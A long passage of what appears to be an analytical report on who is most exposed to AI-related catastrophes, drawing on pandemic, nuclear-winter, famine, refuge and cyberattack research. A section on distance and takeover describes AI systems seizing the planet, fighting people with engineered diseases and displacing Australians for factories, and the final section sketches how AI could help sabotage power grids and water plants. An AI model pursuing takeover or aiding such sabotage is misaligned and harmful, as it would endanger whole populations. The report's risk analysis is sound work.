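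Murray, Lopez and colleagues (2006), in *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality*, examined how much of this variation was due to income. They calculated excess deaths in every place with good death records for the period and compared them with latitude and income per head. The places were 27 countries, 24 US states and nine Indian provinces, according to CIDRAP News' *Study* (2006), a news report on the research. Latitude made no significant difference. Income explained about half of the variance, and an income 10 percent higher went with mortality 9 to 10 percent lower, so a place with twice the income had roughly half the death rate.

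Murray and colleagues used this relationship to estimate how many people a similar virus would have killed in 2004. Their central estimate was 62 million deaths, 96 percent of them in the developing world. They estimated 297,000 deaths in the United States. With a world population of about 6.4 billion and a US population of about 293 million, the virus would have killed roughly 1 percent of humanity and 0.1 percent of Americans.

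The tenfold gap assumes that the 1918 relationship between income and death rates holds at much higher incomes. The US Department of Health and Human Services had estimated that a pandemic of the same severity would kill 1.9 million Americans, which would make an American about two thirds as likely to die as the average person in the world, instead of a tenth as likely. The income relationship also implied that death rates in rich countries would be a third of what they had been in 1918, which the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson called "perhaps a rather optimistic conclusion" in a commentary described by CIDRAP News.

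Michael Osterholm, who directed the University of Minnesota center that publishes CIDRAP News, disputed the idea that rich countries would suffer relatively little. Their hospitals had almost no spare capacity, they imported about 80 percent of their pharmaceuticals, and their shops relied on just-in-time deliveries. "We'll be lucky to have 1918 medical care," he said. He added that people in poor countries might cope better with food shortages because more of them know how to live off a small farm. His objection concerns a pandemic bad enough to disrupt industry and transport. COVID-19 did so only in part, but an engineered pandemic could be much worse.

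The historical figures are also less precise than they look. *Influenza Pandemics in Singapore, a Tropical, Globally Connected City* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2007) estimates Singapore's excess death rate at 0.78 percent when counting only the worst months of 1918, and at 1.8 percent when applying the formula of Murray and colleagues to 1918 through 1920. The estimates it collects for Denmark range from 0.20 to 0.41 percent, and using the higher one would halve the gap with India. *The 1918 influenza pandemic in Montevideo* (Cristina, Pollero and Pellegrino, 2019) reports that excess respiratory deaths in the city were only 0.11 percent of the population in 1918 and 0.16 percent in 1919. Cristina and colleagues warn that researchers used other methods for Kenya and India, where the estimates are many times higher. But differences in method are unlikely to account for all of a gap that large,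 and Uruguay fits the pattern, since its health indicators at the time were close to those of developed countries.

### Differences within countries

Rich people also did better than their poorer neighbors, as they should have if income protected people directly, but the gap was much smaller. Mamelund and colleagues searched for studies of social status in the last five influenza pandemics and found usable ones only for 1918 and 2009. In their pooled analysis of 46 estimates from 35 studies, people of the lowest status had 1.4 times the odds of a bad outcome that people of the highest status had. The ratio was about the same in both pandemics.

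The country a person lived in probably mattered more than their class within it, since the figure of 1.4 for class is far below the 22 for countries. A rich person in a poor country shares its water, crowded streets and often its hospitals, while a poor person in Denmark benefits from generally good nutrition and a competent health service. The comparison is loose, because the pooled studies of class mix infection, hospital admission and death, and some measured the status of a neighborhood instead of a person.

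A few of the studies compared patients who died or needed intensive care with other hospital patients and found no significant effect of status. This suggests most of the inequality arises before patients reach the hospital. Poorer people may catch the virus more often, be in worse health when they do, or never get to a hospital. For example, Lee and colleagues report that 6 to 20 percent of Europeans and better-off Asians in Singapore fell ill, compared with 29 to 30 percent of poorer residents.

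Poor health before the pandemic seems to have been part of the reason in American cities. Acuna-Soto, Viboud and Chowell (2011), in *Influenza and Pneumonia Mortality in 66 Large Cities in the United States*, found that cities with high pneumonia death rates between 1910 and 1917 also tended to have high rates during the pandemic.

Spain's deaths are harder to explain by poverty. *Spatial-temporal excess mortality patterns of the 1918–1919 influenza pandemic in Spain* (Chowell, Erkoreka and colleagues, 2014) found that excess respiratory deaths across 49 provinces ranged from 6 per 10,000 people in the Canary Islands to 170 in Burgos, in the north, a 28-fold difference. Even without the Canaries, which had the advantage of being islands, the difference was about fivefold. Latitude, population density and the share of children in the population together explained about 40 percent of the variation.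 Infant mortality, used as a measure of general health, did not predict a province's total toll. The study had no direct measure of income, so poverty could account for some of the remaining 60 percent, but so could climate or immunity from earlier outbreaks. Similar factors may partly explain the large gaps between countries in 1918, since income explained only half of the variance in Murray and colleagues' data.

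### The milder pandemic of 2009

The influenza pandemic of 2009 killed far fewer people, and researchers disagree about whether health spending affected mortality. Morales, Paget and Spreeuwenberg (2017), in *Possible explanations for why some countries were harder hit by the pandemic*, tested 27 possible causes. A country's age structure explained about 40 percent of the differences in mortality, which was higher in countries with many young people. Health spending explained essentially none. But Nikolopoulos, Bagos and colleagues (2011), in *An Ecological Study of the Determinants of Differences in 2009 Pandemic Influenza*, found that each extra 100 international dollars of public health spending per person was associated with about 2.8 percent lower mortality across 30 European countries.

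The two results conflict less than they seem to. Morales and colleagues measured health spending as a share of national income, but a poor country can spend a large share and still have very little for each patient. Nikolopoulos and colleagues measured it in dollars per person, which is closer to what a hospital can buy. Both studies have other weaknesses. Morales and colleagues had observed death rates for only 20 countries and used simulated rates for the other 170. Nikolopoulos and colleagues' European study covers just 2,896 deaths, all confirmed in a laboratory, so countries that tested more may appear to have lost more people.

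Studies also disagree about antiviral drugs. Morales and colleagues found that the distribution of these drugs did not explain the differences in mortality they studied, but *Supply of Neuraminidase Inhibitors Related to Reduced Influenza A (H1N1) Mortality* links a larger supply to fewer deaths across 62 countries. The benefits of wealth are hard to detect here, perhaps because the virus was so mild.

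### COVID-19, age and vaccines

COVID-19 seemed at first to reverse the pattern of 1918 because rich countries reported the most deaths, mainly because their populations were older. *Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio by age, time, and geography* distinguishes mortality, the share of a whole population that dies, from fatality, the chance that an infected person dies. Fatality is close to what this report calls vulnerability, and with COVID-19 it rose steeply with age. Rickards and Kilpatrick (2023), in *Age-specific SARS-CoV-2 infection fatality rates*, estimated that in New York City in the spring of 2020 the virus killed 0.06 percent of infected people aged 18 to 45 and 4.7 percent of those over 75, a rate nearly 80 times as high.

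Poor countries' young populations gave them a large advantage against COVID-19. *Predicted COVID-19 fatality rates based on age, sex, comorbidities* (Ghisolfi, Almås and colleagues, 2020) calculates that differences in age, sex and existing illness alone would produce a fatality rate of 0.11 percent in western sub-Saharan Africa and 1.07 percent in the rich countries of Asia and the Pacific. But the predictions are based on death rates in countries with advanced hospitals, so the paper treats the figures for poorer countries as minimums.

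*Assessing the burden of COVID-19 in developing countries* (Levin et al., 2022) found that at any given age, an infected person in a developing country was about twice as likely to die as one in a rich country. Developing countries' younger populations roughly canceled this out, so overall fatality was similar, at about 0.5 percent. An infected 70-year-old in a poor country was therefore at much greater risk of dying than the national average suggests. Inequality within rich places also mattered. New York's fatality rates for people under 65 were higher than in most of the other places that Rickards and Kilpatrick examined, though the virus also struck New York early, before doctors knew how to treat it.

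Official death rates in poor countries also fell well short of the true ones, according to *Estimates of the Global Burden of COVID-19*. Governments of low-income countries spent a larger share of their health budgets on fighting the disease than richer governments did, but much less per person. These countries also had the worst access to vaccines. At the end of 2021, a year after vaccinations began in rich countries, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

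Income also affected how long people could stay at home. According to *Global COVID-19 Policy Engagement With Scientific Research Information*, developing countries could not afford to support their populations through long periods of social distancing, and many young people had to go out to work while living with their grandparents. The young survived the virus but could pass it to relatives who were much more likely to die.

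### Occupation

A person's job affects how many people she has to meet during an epidemic and whether she can stop meeting them. Lee and colleagues report that 12 of the 19 nurses at Singapore's General Hospital were ill at the same time in 1918. In the 1957 pandemic, a quarter of the nursing staff in the Malayan town of Taiping fell ill. These figures cover illness, not death, and come from small groups, but they show how quickly a virus can leave health workers too ill to treat patients.

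COVID-19 provided better data, and the highest death rates were not always in medicine. *Excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic among Californians 18–65 years of age* (Chen, Glymour and colleagues, 2021) compared deaths during 2020 with the number expected from earlier years. Deaths among working-age Californians rose by about a fifth overall and by nearly two fifths among food and agriculture workers. Cooks were among the worst affected. Cooks and farm laborers often lacked the training in infection control and the claim on scarce masks that nurses had.

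Some of the excess may have come from conditions outside work. Low-paid workers are more likely to live in crowded homes and to lack health insurance, and death records don't show where a person caught the virus. Risk also varied much less between occupations than between age groups. In California, a healthy 30-year-old cook was far less likely to die of COVID-19 than a retired 80-year-old executive. If a virus killed young and old at similar rates, as an engineered one might, occupation would account for a larger share of the differences in risk.

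### Preparedness and trust

By the usual measures, governments of poor countries are far less able than those of rich countries to detect an epidemic, organize a response and deliver supplies. *A Framework for Improving Policy Priorities in Managing COVID-19 Challenges* reports that more than 70 percent of developing countries scored below 40 out of 100 on an index of health security. Afghanistan had 2.8 doctors per 10,000 people, and Malawi had 25 critical care beds for 19 million people.

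Yet scores of this kind predicted COVID-19 outcomes poorly. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) compared infections and deaths in 177 countries up to September 2021. After adjustment for factors such as age, countries with high preparedness scores did no better on either measure. Age structure explained about 47 percent of the variation in fatality, and national income only about 3 percent. Countries where people trusted their government, and especially one another, had fewer infections.

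Trust may matter because many measures against an epidemic depend on cooperation. A government can order people to stay at home, but it can't watch every household, and people are more willing to comply if they expect their neighbors to do the same. The study shows only a correlation, though, and trusting countries such as Denmark have other advantages that are hard to separate from trust. The study also doesn't show that doctors and hospital beds were useless. The preparedness scores reflected plans and facilities, some of which governments failed to use, and several rich countries with high scores handled the pandemic badly.

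### Whether weak states face more risk from AI

In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue that AI threatens countries with weak institutions more than others. They point to the Global South's recurring wars, reliance on cheap labor for export, weak regulators and often corrupt courts. As far as they knew, no regulator in the region had investigated how anyone was using AI. They think AI could worsen armed conflict, unemployment and repression in these countries, and that efforts to control it after its release could come too late.

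Their case is strongest for these gradual or political harms. They say that deaths in the Global South from misaligned AI would be particularly unjust, because other countries develop the technology and get most of the benefit, but they don't argue that people there are more likely to die. Their claim about injustice concerns responsibility, like the one Bostrom and colleagues illustrated with the girl in Azerbaijan, and it would hold even if everyone were equally exposed.

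Abungu and colleagues discuss AI-designed biological weapons under the heading of armed conflict. They expect governments and armed groups to want such weapons. Most of the world's wars are in Africa, Asia and the Middle East, so a weapon that did not spread from person to person would endanger people near those wars much more than people elsewhere. But a contagious virus would spread beyond the war zone, and it could reach a distant capital by plane before anyone recognized it.

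Weak states may also be slow to notice an outbreak. Doctors in Singapore at first attributed some of the 1918 influenza deaths to malaria. In the Straits Settlements, the group of British colonies that included Singapore, the overall death rate in 1918 was no higher than in 1911, a bad year for malaria. Lee and colleagues suggest that a new pandemic could go unrecognized in a poor region where many people are already dying of infections. Capable governments miss outbreaks too. The authorities in Singapore did not at first detect SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, when it arrived in 2003, within weeks of its appearance in southern China.

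This matters for proposals to make society more resilient to AI instead of trying to keep every dangerous model out of circulation. Resilience to epidemics requires clean water, working clinics, vaccination programs and supply chains that hold up during a quarantine. A government with these things might decide it can tolerate the release of a risky model. But once anyone can download the model, it also endangers countries that have none of them, so safety in the developer's own country is a poor test of whether to release it.

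The argument has limits, because some defenses are hard to invent but easy to copy, as airport security procedures were after the September 11 attacks, and others can be bought. The term "developing world" also covers both India, which makes vaccines on an enormous scale, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, whose government struggles to control its own territory. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, argue that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could influence how safely companies build AI, because they may host the data centers, supply the workers who rate AI systems' answers, and vote on international rules. But the states with this influence tend to be the stronger ones, so it offers little protection to people in the weakest.

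### What changes when the virus is deadlier

The great majority of people infected with influenza in 1918 or with COVID-19 survived. An engineered virus might kill a larger share, which would change how much medical care can do. Suppose, for illustration, that poor care multiplies a patient's odds of dying (deaths divided by survivors) by four. The table shows the effect for viruses of increasing deadliness.

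| Infected people who die with good care | Infected people who die with poor care | Difference (percentage points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| 10% | 31% | 21 | 3.1 |
| 33% | 67% | 33 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 97% | 7 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 99.7% | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The ratio falls steadily as the virus gets deadlier, since nobody's chance of dying can exceed 100 percent, but the difference rises before it falls. A good hospital saves three people in every hundred from the mildest of these viruses, 33 from the one that kills a third of its patients, and fewer than one from the deadliest. Medical care would therefore lose most of its importance only against a virus that killed nearly everyone. Against a virus between the mildest and the deadliest, it could create a larger gap between rich and poor countries than it did during COVID-19.

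That assumes hospitals keep working. No country has enough intensive care beds for even 1 percent of its people. If a virus made a large part of the population critically ill within weeks, most patients in rich countries would go without the care their hospitals can normally give, and their chance of dying would move toward the figures in the second column of the table. This is another form of Osterholm's objection to Murray and colleagues, and it is more convincing for a very deadly virus than for influenza.

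Avoiding infection, by contrast, remains valuable even when a virus is far more lethal. Suppose a virus infects 10 percent of people in a rich neighborhood and 30 percent in a poor one, a gap close to the one in Singapore. If it kills 0.5 percent of those infected, 5 people in 10,000 die in the rich neighborhood and 15 in the poor one. If it kills half, 500 and 1,500 die. The poor neighborhood's risk is three times as high in both cases, but the difference grows from 10 deaths per 10,000 people to 1,000. The gap would close only if the virus were so contagious that it infected almost everyone in both neighborhoods.

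Income would still help people avoid infection, though partly for new reasons. In 1918 money could buy food, warmth and nursing, but no drug could cure the disease. Against a much deadlier virus, money would help most if people used it early to keep away from others. A family with savings and a large house could stay indoors for months and buy good respirators before they ran out. It could also go somewhere remote, though a sealed shelter would be safer.

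The same is true of governments. Cristina and colleagues estimated that in Montevideo each person with influenza infected about two others, and assumed about three days between one infection and the next. At that rate new cases grow tenfold in ten days, so a government that closed its borders and schools ten days later than its neighbor would start with about ten times as many infections, however good its hospitals were. Speed depends partly on state capacity, since identifying the virus takes staffed laboratories, and partly on whether people do as the government asks. Fear of a virus that killed half the people it infected might persuade those who ignored the COVID-19 rules to comply, or it might make them flee the cities and carry the virus with them.

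Close connections to the rest of the world could put rich people at a disadvantage. Lee and colleagues found that the pandemics of the twentieth century spread through Singapore within about four weeks, and they warn that trading cities may suffer early and have higher death rates, because a virus can arrive before anyone has put a plan into effect. An attacker who wanted to spread a virus quickly would also have reason to release it in a busy airport. People in London or New York might then have only days to react, while people in a village with few visitors might have weeks. If the villagers heard the warning and had enough food, that delay could protect them more than living near a hospital would.

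Unequal access to vaccines might matter less than it did with COVID-19. If a virus spread around the world within a few months, before anyone could make a vaccine, people in rich and poor countries would be equally without one. Countries that already had stocks of masks and respirators would have an advantage, as would the people they chose to supply. If there were a vaccine, unequal access could kill many more people than it did with COVID-19, when rich countries bought most of the early supply and people in poor countries had to wait a year or more, because the virus would be deadlier.

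Occupation would probably matter more. During COVID-19, nurses, cooks and farm workers faced a somewhat higher risk than other people their age, and most kept working. If a virus killed half the people it infected, many would refuse to work, and those who stayed would be in far greater danger than people who could work from home. Their risk would depend heavily on whether they had a respirator that fit. A nurse with good equipment could be safer than a cook without any, even though the nurse spends the whole day among infected people.

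## War and food shortage: where people live

AI could help start a large war in several ways. Commanders who rely on it to interpret warnings might have only minutes to notice that it had mistaken something harmless for an attack. A government that expected a rival to gain a lasting advantage from advanced AI might strike first. Armed forces could also lose control of weapons that fire without human approval, as in Critch and Tsimerman's story about drones that retaliate automatically. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, lists new technology that might upset the balance between nuclear powers as one reason for concern about nuclear war. *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* cites estimates that the chance of nuclear war is 0.3 to 3 percent a year. Those estimates cover war from every cause, but only the risk that AI adds counts toward a person's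 exposure to AI risk.

A person's chance of dying in a nuclear war depends largely on where they live. Nuclear weapons kill people near their targets through blast, fire and fallout. People thousands of miles away could also starve if smoke from burning cities dims the sun and countries stop selling one another food.

### People near the targets

*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviews which parts of the world could best withstand a global catastrophe. According to the review, the people in most danger from the direct effects of nuclear weapons live in the nine countries that have them. Countries in conflict with a nuclear power, such as Ukraine and Iran, are also in danger, as are nuclear powers' allies. An attack on one NATO member could draw in the rest, and Japan and Australia may be at higher risk because they rely on American nuclear protection. Remote islands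 are unlikely targets, and no country in the Southern Hemisphere has nuclear weapons.

The United States and China lead the world in AI and both have nuclear weapons, so a programmer in San Francisco is probably more likely to die in nuclear explosions than a girl in Azerbaijan, despite being wealthier. This is close to what Beck called the boomerang effect, in which risks eventually harm the people who produce or profit from them. Within a targeted country, people far from cities and military bases are safer, and a family with a car and somewhere to go could leave if it had warning.

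Fallout extends the danger beyond the targets. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) explains that weapons exploding at or near the ground throw up debris that comes down as highly radioactive local fallout within 24 hours. Finer particles travel around the world and last longer. The US Congress, which ordered the study, didn't include fallout in the committee's task, so the study doesn't estimate how many people fallout would kill.

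### From soot to hunger

Nuclear explosions would set fire to cities and industrial areas, and the largest fires could carry soot into the stratosphere. Soot can stay there for years because the stratosphere lies above the rain clouds that would wash it out. It spreads around the world and absorbs sunlight, which makes the ground darker and colder and reduces rainfall. Crops then ripen too late or freeze, and countries that normally export food keep it for themselves. Pham, García Martínez and colleagues (2022) note in *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* that the world's food stocks would last only a few months, while the cold would last for years.

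The most widely cited estimates of the resulting hunger come from a team led by the climate scientist Lili Xia, which combined models of the climate, crops and fisheries in 2022. Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* reports that the team assumed all international trade in food would stop, and that Xia acknowledges many simplifications. For the figures below, the team also assumed that people would eat half of the grain now fed to livestock, and that each country would give as many people as possible just enough food to survive and everyone else none.

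In the smallest war the team considered, India and Pakistan explode 100 nuclear weapons over each other's cities and put 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. The explosions kill 27 million people, and 255 million have no food by the end of the second year. In the largest war, Russia fights the United States and its allies, and 4,400 weapons produce 150 million tonnes of soot. Farmland cools by as much as 15°C (during the last ice age the world was about 5°C colder than now). The explosions kill 360 million people, and 5.3 billion have no food two years later.

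Most of these people would be far from any explosion. The largest war includes attacks on the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom, which had about 2.1 billion inhabitants in 2010, the year of the team's population data. Even if all of them survived the attacks and then ran out of food, more than 3 billion of the 5.3 billion would be in countries that were not attacked.

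The table shows how much the food available in several countries would change in the second year. It covers only the effects of soot and the end of trade, not the destruction in the countries at war.

| Country | India–Pakistan war, 27 million tonnes of soot | India–Pakistan war, 47 million tonnes | US–Russia war, 150 million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | −81% | −89% | −99% |
| China | −60% | −82% | −99.6% |
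| United States | −33% | −79% | −99% |
| United Kingdom | −27% | −72% | −94% |
| France | +28% | +11% | −99% |
| India | +3% | −18% | −65% |
| Pakistan | +22% | −16% | −84% |
| World | −17% | −37% | −77% |

A war between India and Pakistan could therefore reduce food supplies by a far larger share in Russia and China than in India or Pakistan, because farms nearer the equator can cool by several degrees and still produce a crop. France gains food in both of the smaller wars because people could eat the large amount of grain it now feeds to animals. Rich countries tend to produce more meat, so they tend to have more of this grain in reserve.

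In the smaller wars, hunger depends largely on whether countries share food. If everyone received an equal portion, wasted nothing and ate all the crops now fed to animals, there would be enough food even with 47 million tonnes of soot. Without trade, and with half of the animal feed still going to animals, the same war would leave 2.5 billion people with no food. Even in a year with normal weather and no war, ending trade would leave about 5 percent of humanity without enough food, on the team's figures. Many countries in Africa and the Middle East depend on imported grain and would suffer when exporters stopped selling it.

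Pham and colleagues expect low-income people in developing countries to be most at risk of starvation, since food prices would rise beyond what they could afford. That pattern is likely after a limited war, but after the largest one, the United States and Russia would have almost no harvest, and money would help only if someone had food to sell.

Preparation could change these outcomes. Pham and colleagues worked out diets from foods people could still produce under a darkened sky, such as potatoes, seaweed, sugar made from plant fiber, and protein from bacteria that feed on methane. They found no life-threatening deficiencies if governments had prepared and responded well. Some of these foods, though not seaweed or potatoes, need factories and engineers, so industrial countries would have an advantage in producing them.

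### How much soot would rise

All of these estimates depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, which researchers disagree about. *Extinction of the human species* contrasts Xia's results with those of Reisner and colleagues, who predict that the fires would produce and spread less soot and do less harm. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) traces the dispute back to the 1980s. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally found severe cooling, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have generally doubted it. Ross sides with the university scientists. He argues that the laboratories benefit from an aggressive nuclear policy, which would make less sense if the smoke from a successful first strike starved the attacker. This conflict of interest is a good reason to check the laboratories' work, but it doesn't show that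 their models of fire are wrong.

The National Academies' committee left the dispute unresolved. According to Ross, the studies it reviewed largely agree that a great deal of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but disagree about whether that much would reach it. The committee found the greatest uncertainty in the fires and in how people would respond. Modern cities contain different materials from those that burned in the Second World War, and nobody knows how well rubble burns. The committee also thought countries would be more likely to use about half of their arsenals than all of them. Its scenario for a large war has 2,000 warheads, less than half as many as Xia's team assumed, though it warned the real number could be considerably higher or lower. A United Nations panel is due to report on the question in 2027.

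The New Zealand researchers Boyd and Wilson mention an intermediate estimate that a war between the United States and Russia would produce 30 million tonnes of soot, with a 90 percent range of 14 to 66 million. Interpolating between the results of Xia's team suggests that this amount would leave about 1.6 billion people without food, instead of 5.3 billion.

The amount of soot also affects which people are most exposed. With very little soot, the dead would be mostly people near the targets and poor people in countries that import food. A rich person in a country that stayed out of the war would be fairly safe. With 150 million tonnes, money would help much less, as it would with a very deadly virus. A rich family in Toronto or Stockholm could be in more danger than a poor family in Australia.

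### Why no region is safe from everything

Jehn and colleagues asked more broadly which places could best withstand any of several global catastrophes. They searched a catalog of academic work, screened 3,200 results and found 75 relevant documents. Experts on subjects such as volcanoes and cyberattacks then joined the project and added 77 documents that the search had missed. The team used these 152 documents to list what helps a society survive each hazard. They also counted how often the documents described each country as resilient or vulnerable, and added other countries that seemed to fit the list.

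A country's position in the review depends on how often researchers have mentioned it or how well it fits their criteria, not on an estimate of how many of its inhabitants would survive. The hazards fall into three groups: events that block sunlight, events that disable infrastructure, and epidemics. AI could not plausibly cause an eruption or an asteroid impact, but the damage these do to harvests is similar to that of a nuclear winter.

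| Hazard | Who does relatively well | Who does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear winter | Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, Solomon Islands, Vanuatu, much of South America and southern Africa | United States, Canada, Russia, China, central and eastern Europe, North Korea |
| Large volcanic eruption | Australia; countries that monitor their volcanoes well, such as Japan | Southeast Asia, the Mediterranean, the Pacific Northwest |
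| Asteroid impact | People on high ground far from the sea | People on low coasts |
| Solar storm that damages power grids | Countries far from the polar regions, or with good forecasts | Canada, northern United States, United Kingdom, Scandinavia, Russia, New Zealand |
| Electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere | Countries outside nuclear alliances and conflicts | Likely targets and their close neighbors |
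| Cyberattack on power grids | Countries with older grids that staff can run by hand, or with strong cyber defenses | Countries with highly digital grids |
| Epidemic | Australia, New Zealand, Scandinavia, Canada, Switzerland | Much of Africa and the Middle East |

Australia is the only country directly named in the documents as resilient in all three groups. It grows far more food than it needs, has several climate zones, and can close its borders. But it depends on imported fuel, medicine and fertilizer, and its alliance with the United States could make it a target. Jehn and colleagues conclude that no place is resilient to every catastrophe they examined.

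A feature that protects people in one disaster can endanger them in another. An island can keep out a virus, but it is far from help when its power grid fails. Heavy industry could produce emergency food during a nuclear winter, but it relies on electricity and complicated supply chains. High-yield farms provide a bigger reserve than small ones until fertilizer and pesticides run out. Farmers who now use little of either could expect roughly their usual harvest after a collapse of industry, so some poor rural areas would fare better than rich ones. Osterholm said something similar about pandemics.

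Cities do badly under almost every hazard because they need food deliveries every day. Jehn and colleagues compared countries, but they warn that differences within a country can also be enormous. A farmer in a vulnerable country may have better prospects than someone in an apartment in a resilient one. The review cites a finding that a nuclear winter could freeze pipes and damage most drinking water systems north of 25 degrees latitude, an area that includes nearly all of the United States, Europe and China.

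Unlike geography, some protections can be changed. In the review, competent government, low corruption, social trust and low inequality are advantages against every hazard, with few drawbacks. Wealth also helps, and the countries that do well tend to have middle or high incomes. According to the review, health security scores generally predicted excess deaths during COVID-19, particularly outside islands. That conflicts with the analysis of 177 countries, in which preparedness scores predicted very little. The studies used different measures of death and different periods, so it is still unclear how useful these scores are.

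The evidence for islands is clearer. During COVID-19, islands had about 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194 elsewhere, even though their health security scores were generally lower. Places that tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it, many of them islands, averaged no excess deaths in 2020 and 2021.

Jehn and colleagues admit that Australia and New Zealand may look good partly because a small group of researchers has studied them so much. Uruguay fits many of the criteria but has attracted little research. Boyd belongs to the group that studied Australia and New Zealand and also co-wrote the review, so the review does not independently confirm his earlier work.

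### Islands with plenty of food and little fuel

Boyd and Wilson applied an early version of the crop-loss estimates from Xia's team to 38 island countries to see which could still produce 2,200 kilocalories per person per day after a war that released 150 million tonnes of soot. Only Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu could. In their preliminary figures, which they later revised slightly, Australia could feed 85 million people beyond its own population, and New Zealand about 4 million.

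The surplus from all five would feed about 90 million extra people, less than 2 percent of the 5.3 billion without food. The islands' inhabitants make up about 0.4 percent of humanity. An island refuge can therefore make its residents much safer without much changing the average person's chances. Xia's team expected Australia and New Zealand to face an influx of refugees, and people with money or foreign passports could arrive before the borders closed. Some wealthy foreigners have already bought retreats in New Zealand.

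Producing enough food does not guarantee that people can eat it. Boyd and Wilson think that after a nuclear war New Zealand could decline to something like 18th-century farming, even if no bomb fell on it. The country depends on trade for refined fuel and for parts it can't make, and as these ran out, farm machines, trucks, refrigeration and communications could fail one after another. Boyd and Wilson disagree here with the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote that it was hard to see why New Zealand wouldn't come through a nuclear winter with most of its technology and institutions intact.

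New Zealand normally exports almost four times as much food energy as its people eat, most of it dairy. Even after the worst nuclear winter in the study, the dairy products it now exports could cover 142 percent of its people's needs. But the dairy industry needs diesel, trucks that collect milk every day, and large factories that turn it into powder. Without these, farmers could have plenty of milk but no way to get it to the cities.

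In *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, Wilson, Payne and Boyd (2023) looked at crops that survive frost and need less processing, such as wheat and carrots. For New Zealand, they used crop losses of 8 percent after a small nuclear war, 28 percent after a mid-sized one and 61 percent after the largest. If trade stopped but the climate stayed the same, the country's present production of these crops would cover only 74 percent of the food needed to feed everyone. A 61 percent loss would reduce that to 29 percent.

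These shortfalls do not mean people would starve, because Wilson and colleagues left out milk, meat and less hardy crops, and farmers could plant more wheat. But most farming in New Zealand relies on imported seed, diesel, machine parts, fertilizer and pesticides, so replanting would be difficult after trade stopped. Fertilizer might be a smaller problem than fuel. Jehn and colleagues point out that the country makes its own nitrogen fertilizer, and that phosphorus already in the soil could last for years or decades.

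Boyd and Wilson (2025), in *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*, worked out how one city could feed itself with very little fuel. They chose Palmerston North, which has about 90,000 people, close to the median for cities worldwide. They used aerial images to measure the lawns, parks and sports fields where people could grow food. In a normal climate, these would feed a fifth of the residents. Potatoes grown on another 1,140 hectares just outside the city, an area about a third the size of its built-up land, could feed the rest. A further 110 hectares of canola would provide enough biodiesel for the farm machinery.

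That is a modest amount of land, and it suggests that a city in a farming region could survive the loss of trade if it prepared, which would include building the biodiesel refinery. After the worst nuclear winter, yields would fall to 39 percent of normal, so the city would need at least two and a half times as much land. Palmerston North also consists mostly of houses with gardens, in a country with few people and a lot of farmland. A city of apartment blocks of the same size would have much less space to plant, and a megacity would have to bring in food from much farther away.

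### Distance and takeover

Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) argued in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* that isolated refuges could keep some people alive through many catastrophes and let them rebuild afterwards. The evidence on war and famine supports this for refuges that can feed themselves, and so does the experience of islands during COVID-19. Boyd and Wilson's earlier study of epidemics, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, also favored islands but found that even the best candidates had weaknesses.

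Living in a remote place protects people from only some AI risks. Distance helps against a bomb aimed elsewhere, a virus that has yet to arrive or a famine that will end, but it does little against AI systems that already control the planet. Those systems could reach New Zealand as easily as Nebraska, and they might never leave, so a store of food would only keep people alive for a while. Jehn and colleagues did not review takeover, and Australia's good record against the hazards they did review is almost no evidence of how it would fare in one.

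Remoteness could save people while the outcome was undecided, since isolated communities were the main obstacle in RAND's pathogen scenario. If the AI lost, or fought mostly with engineered diseases and conventional weapons, islanders would be more likely to survive than people in the countries where the fighting took place. Greenblatt estimates that the fighting accounts for somewhat more of the deaths short of extinction than industrial expansion does, so this advantage could matter.

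Once the AI had won, a sparsely populated region might even be a bad place to live. Australia has strong sunlight, large mineral deposits and plenty of open land, which would make it a good site for the AI's solar panels and factories. Its inhabitants might therefore lose their homes earlier than people in cloudier, more crowded countries. No one knows where construction would begin, but the features that make Australia a good refuge from a nuclear winter would not protect its inhabitants from this.

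## Cyberattacks and strikes on data centers: dependence and proximity

Money helps people survive most epidemics and famines, but people with money also tend to live in places that stop working without electricity and computer networks. A family in a modern apartment needs both for water, heat, food and medicine, while a family that draws water from a well and eats its own grain might hardly notice an outage for weeks. If AI helped someone bring down power grids, people in rich, highly connected places would have the most to lose at first.

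Attackers can also target data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI and much of the internet. An attack endangers people who work or live nearby and cuts off services to people who may be far away. Iran's strikes in March 2026, the first deliberate wartime strikes on commercial data centers, provide some evidence about who gets hurt.

### How AI could help attackers

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes several ways to sabotage a power or water system remotely. An attacker could hack large numbers of digital thermostats and switch them on and off every few minutes. The resulting surges could burn out transformers, the equipment that changes the voltage of electricity, which can take years to replace. At a water treatment plant, an attacker could falsify sensor readings so that contaminated water reached taps unnoticed.

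When Hendrycks and colleagues wrote, only governments and very skilled groups could mount destructive cyberattacks. The standard example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. They expect AI to give many more people this ability, because it can search for weaknesses continuously and attack many targets at once.

AI can also help defenders find weaknesses, but defenders still have to fix them. Operators of power and water systems often leave known flaws unrepaired for years, either because they can't shut the system down to install an update or because the company that wrote the software has closed. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore think attackers have the advantage against these systems, though not against web browsers, which get frequent updates.

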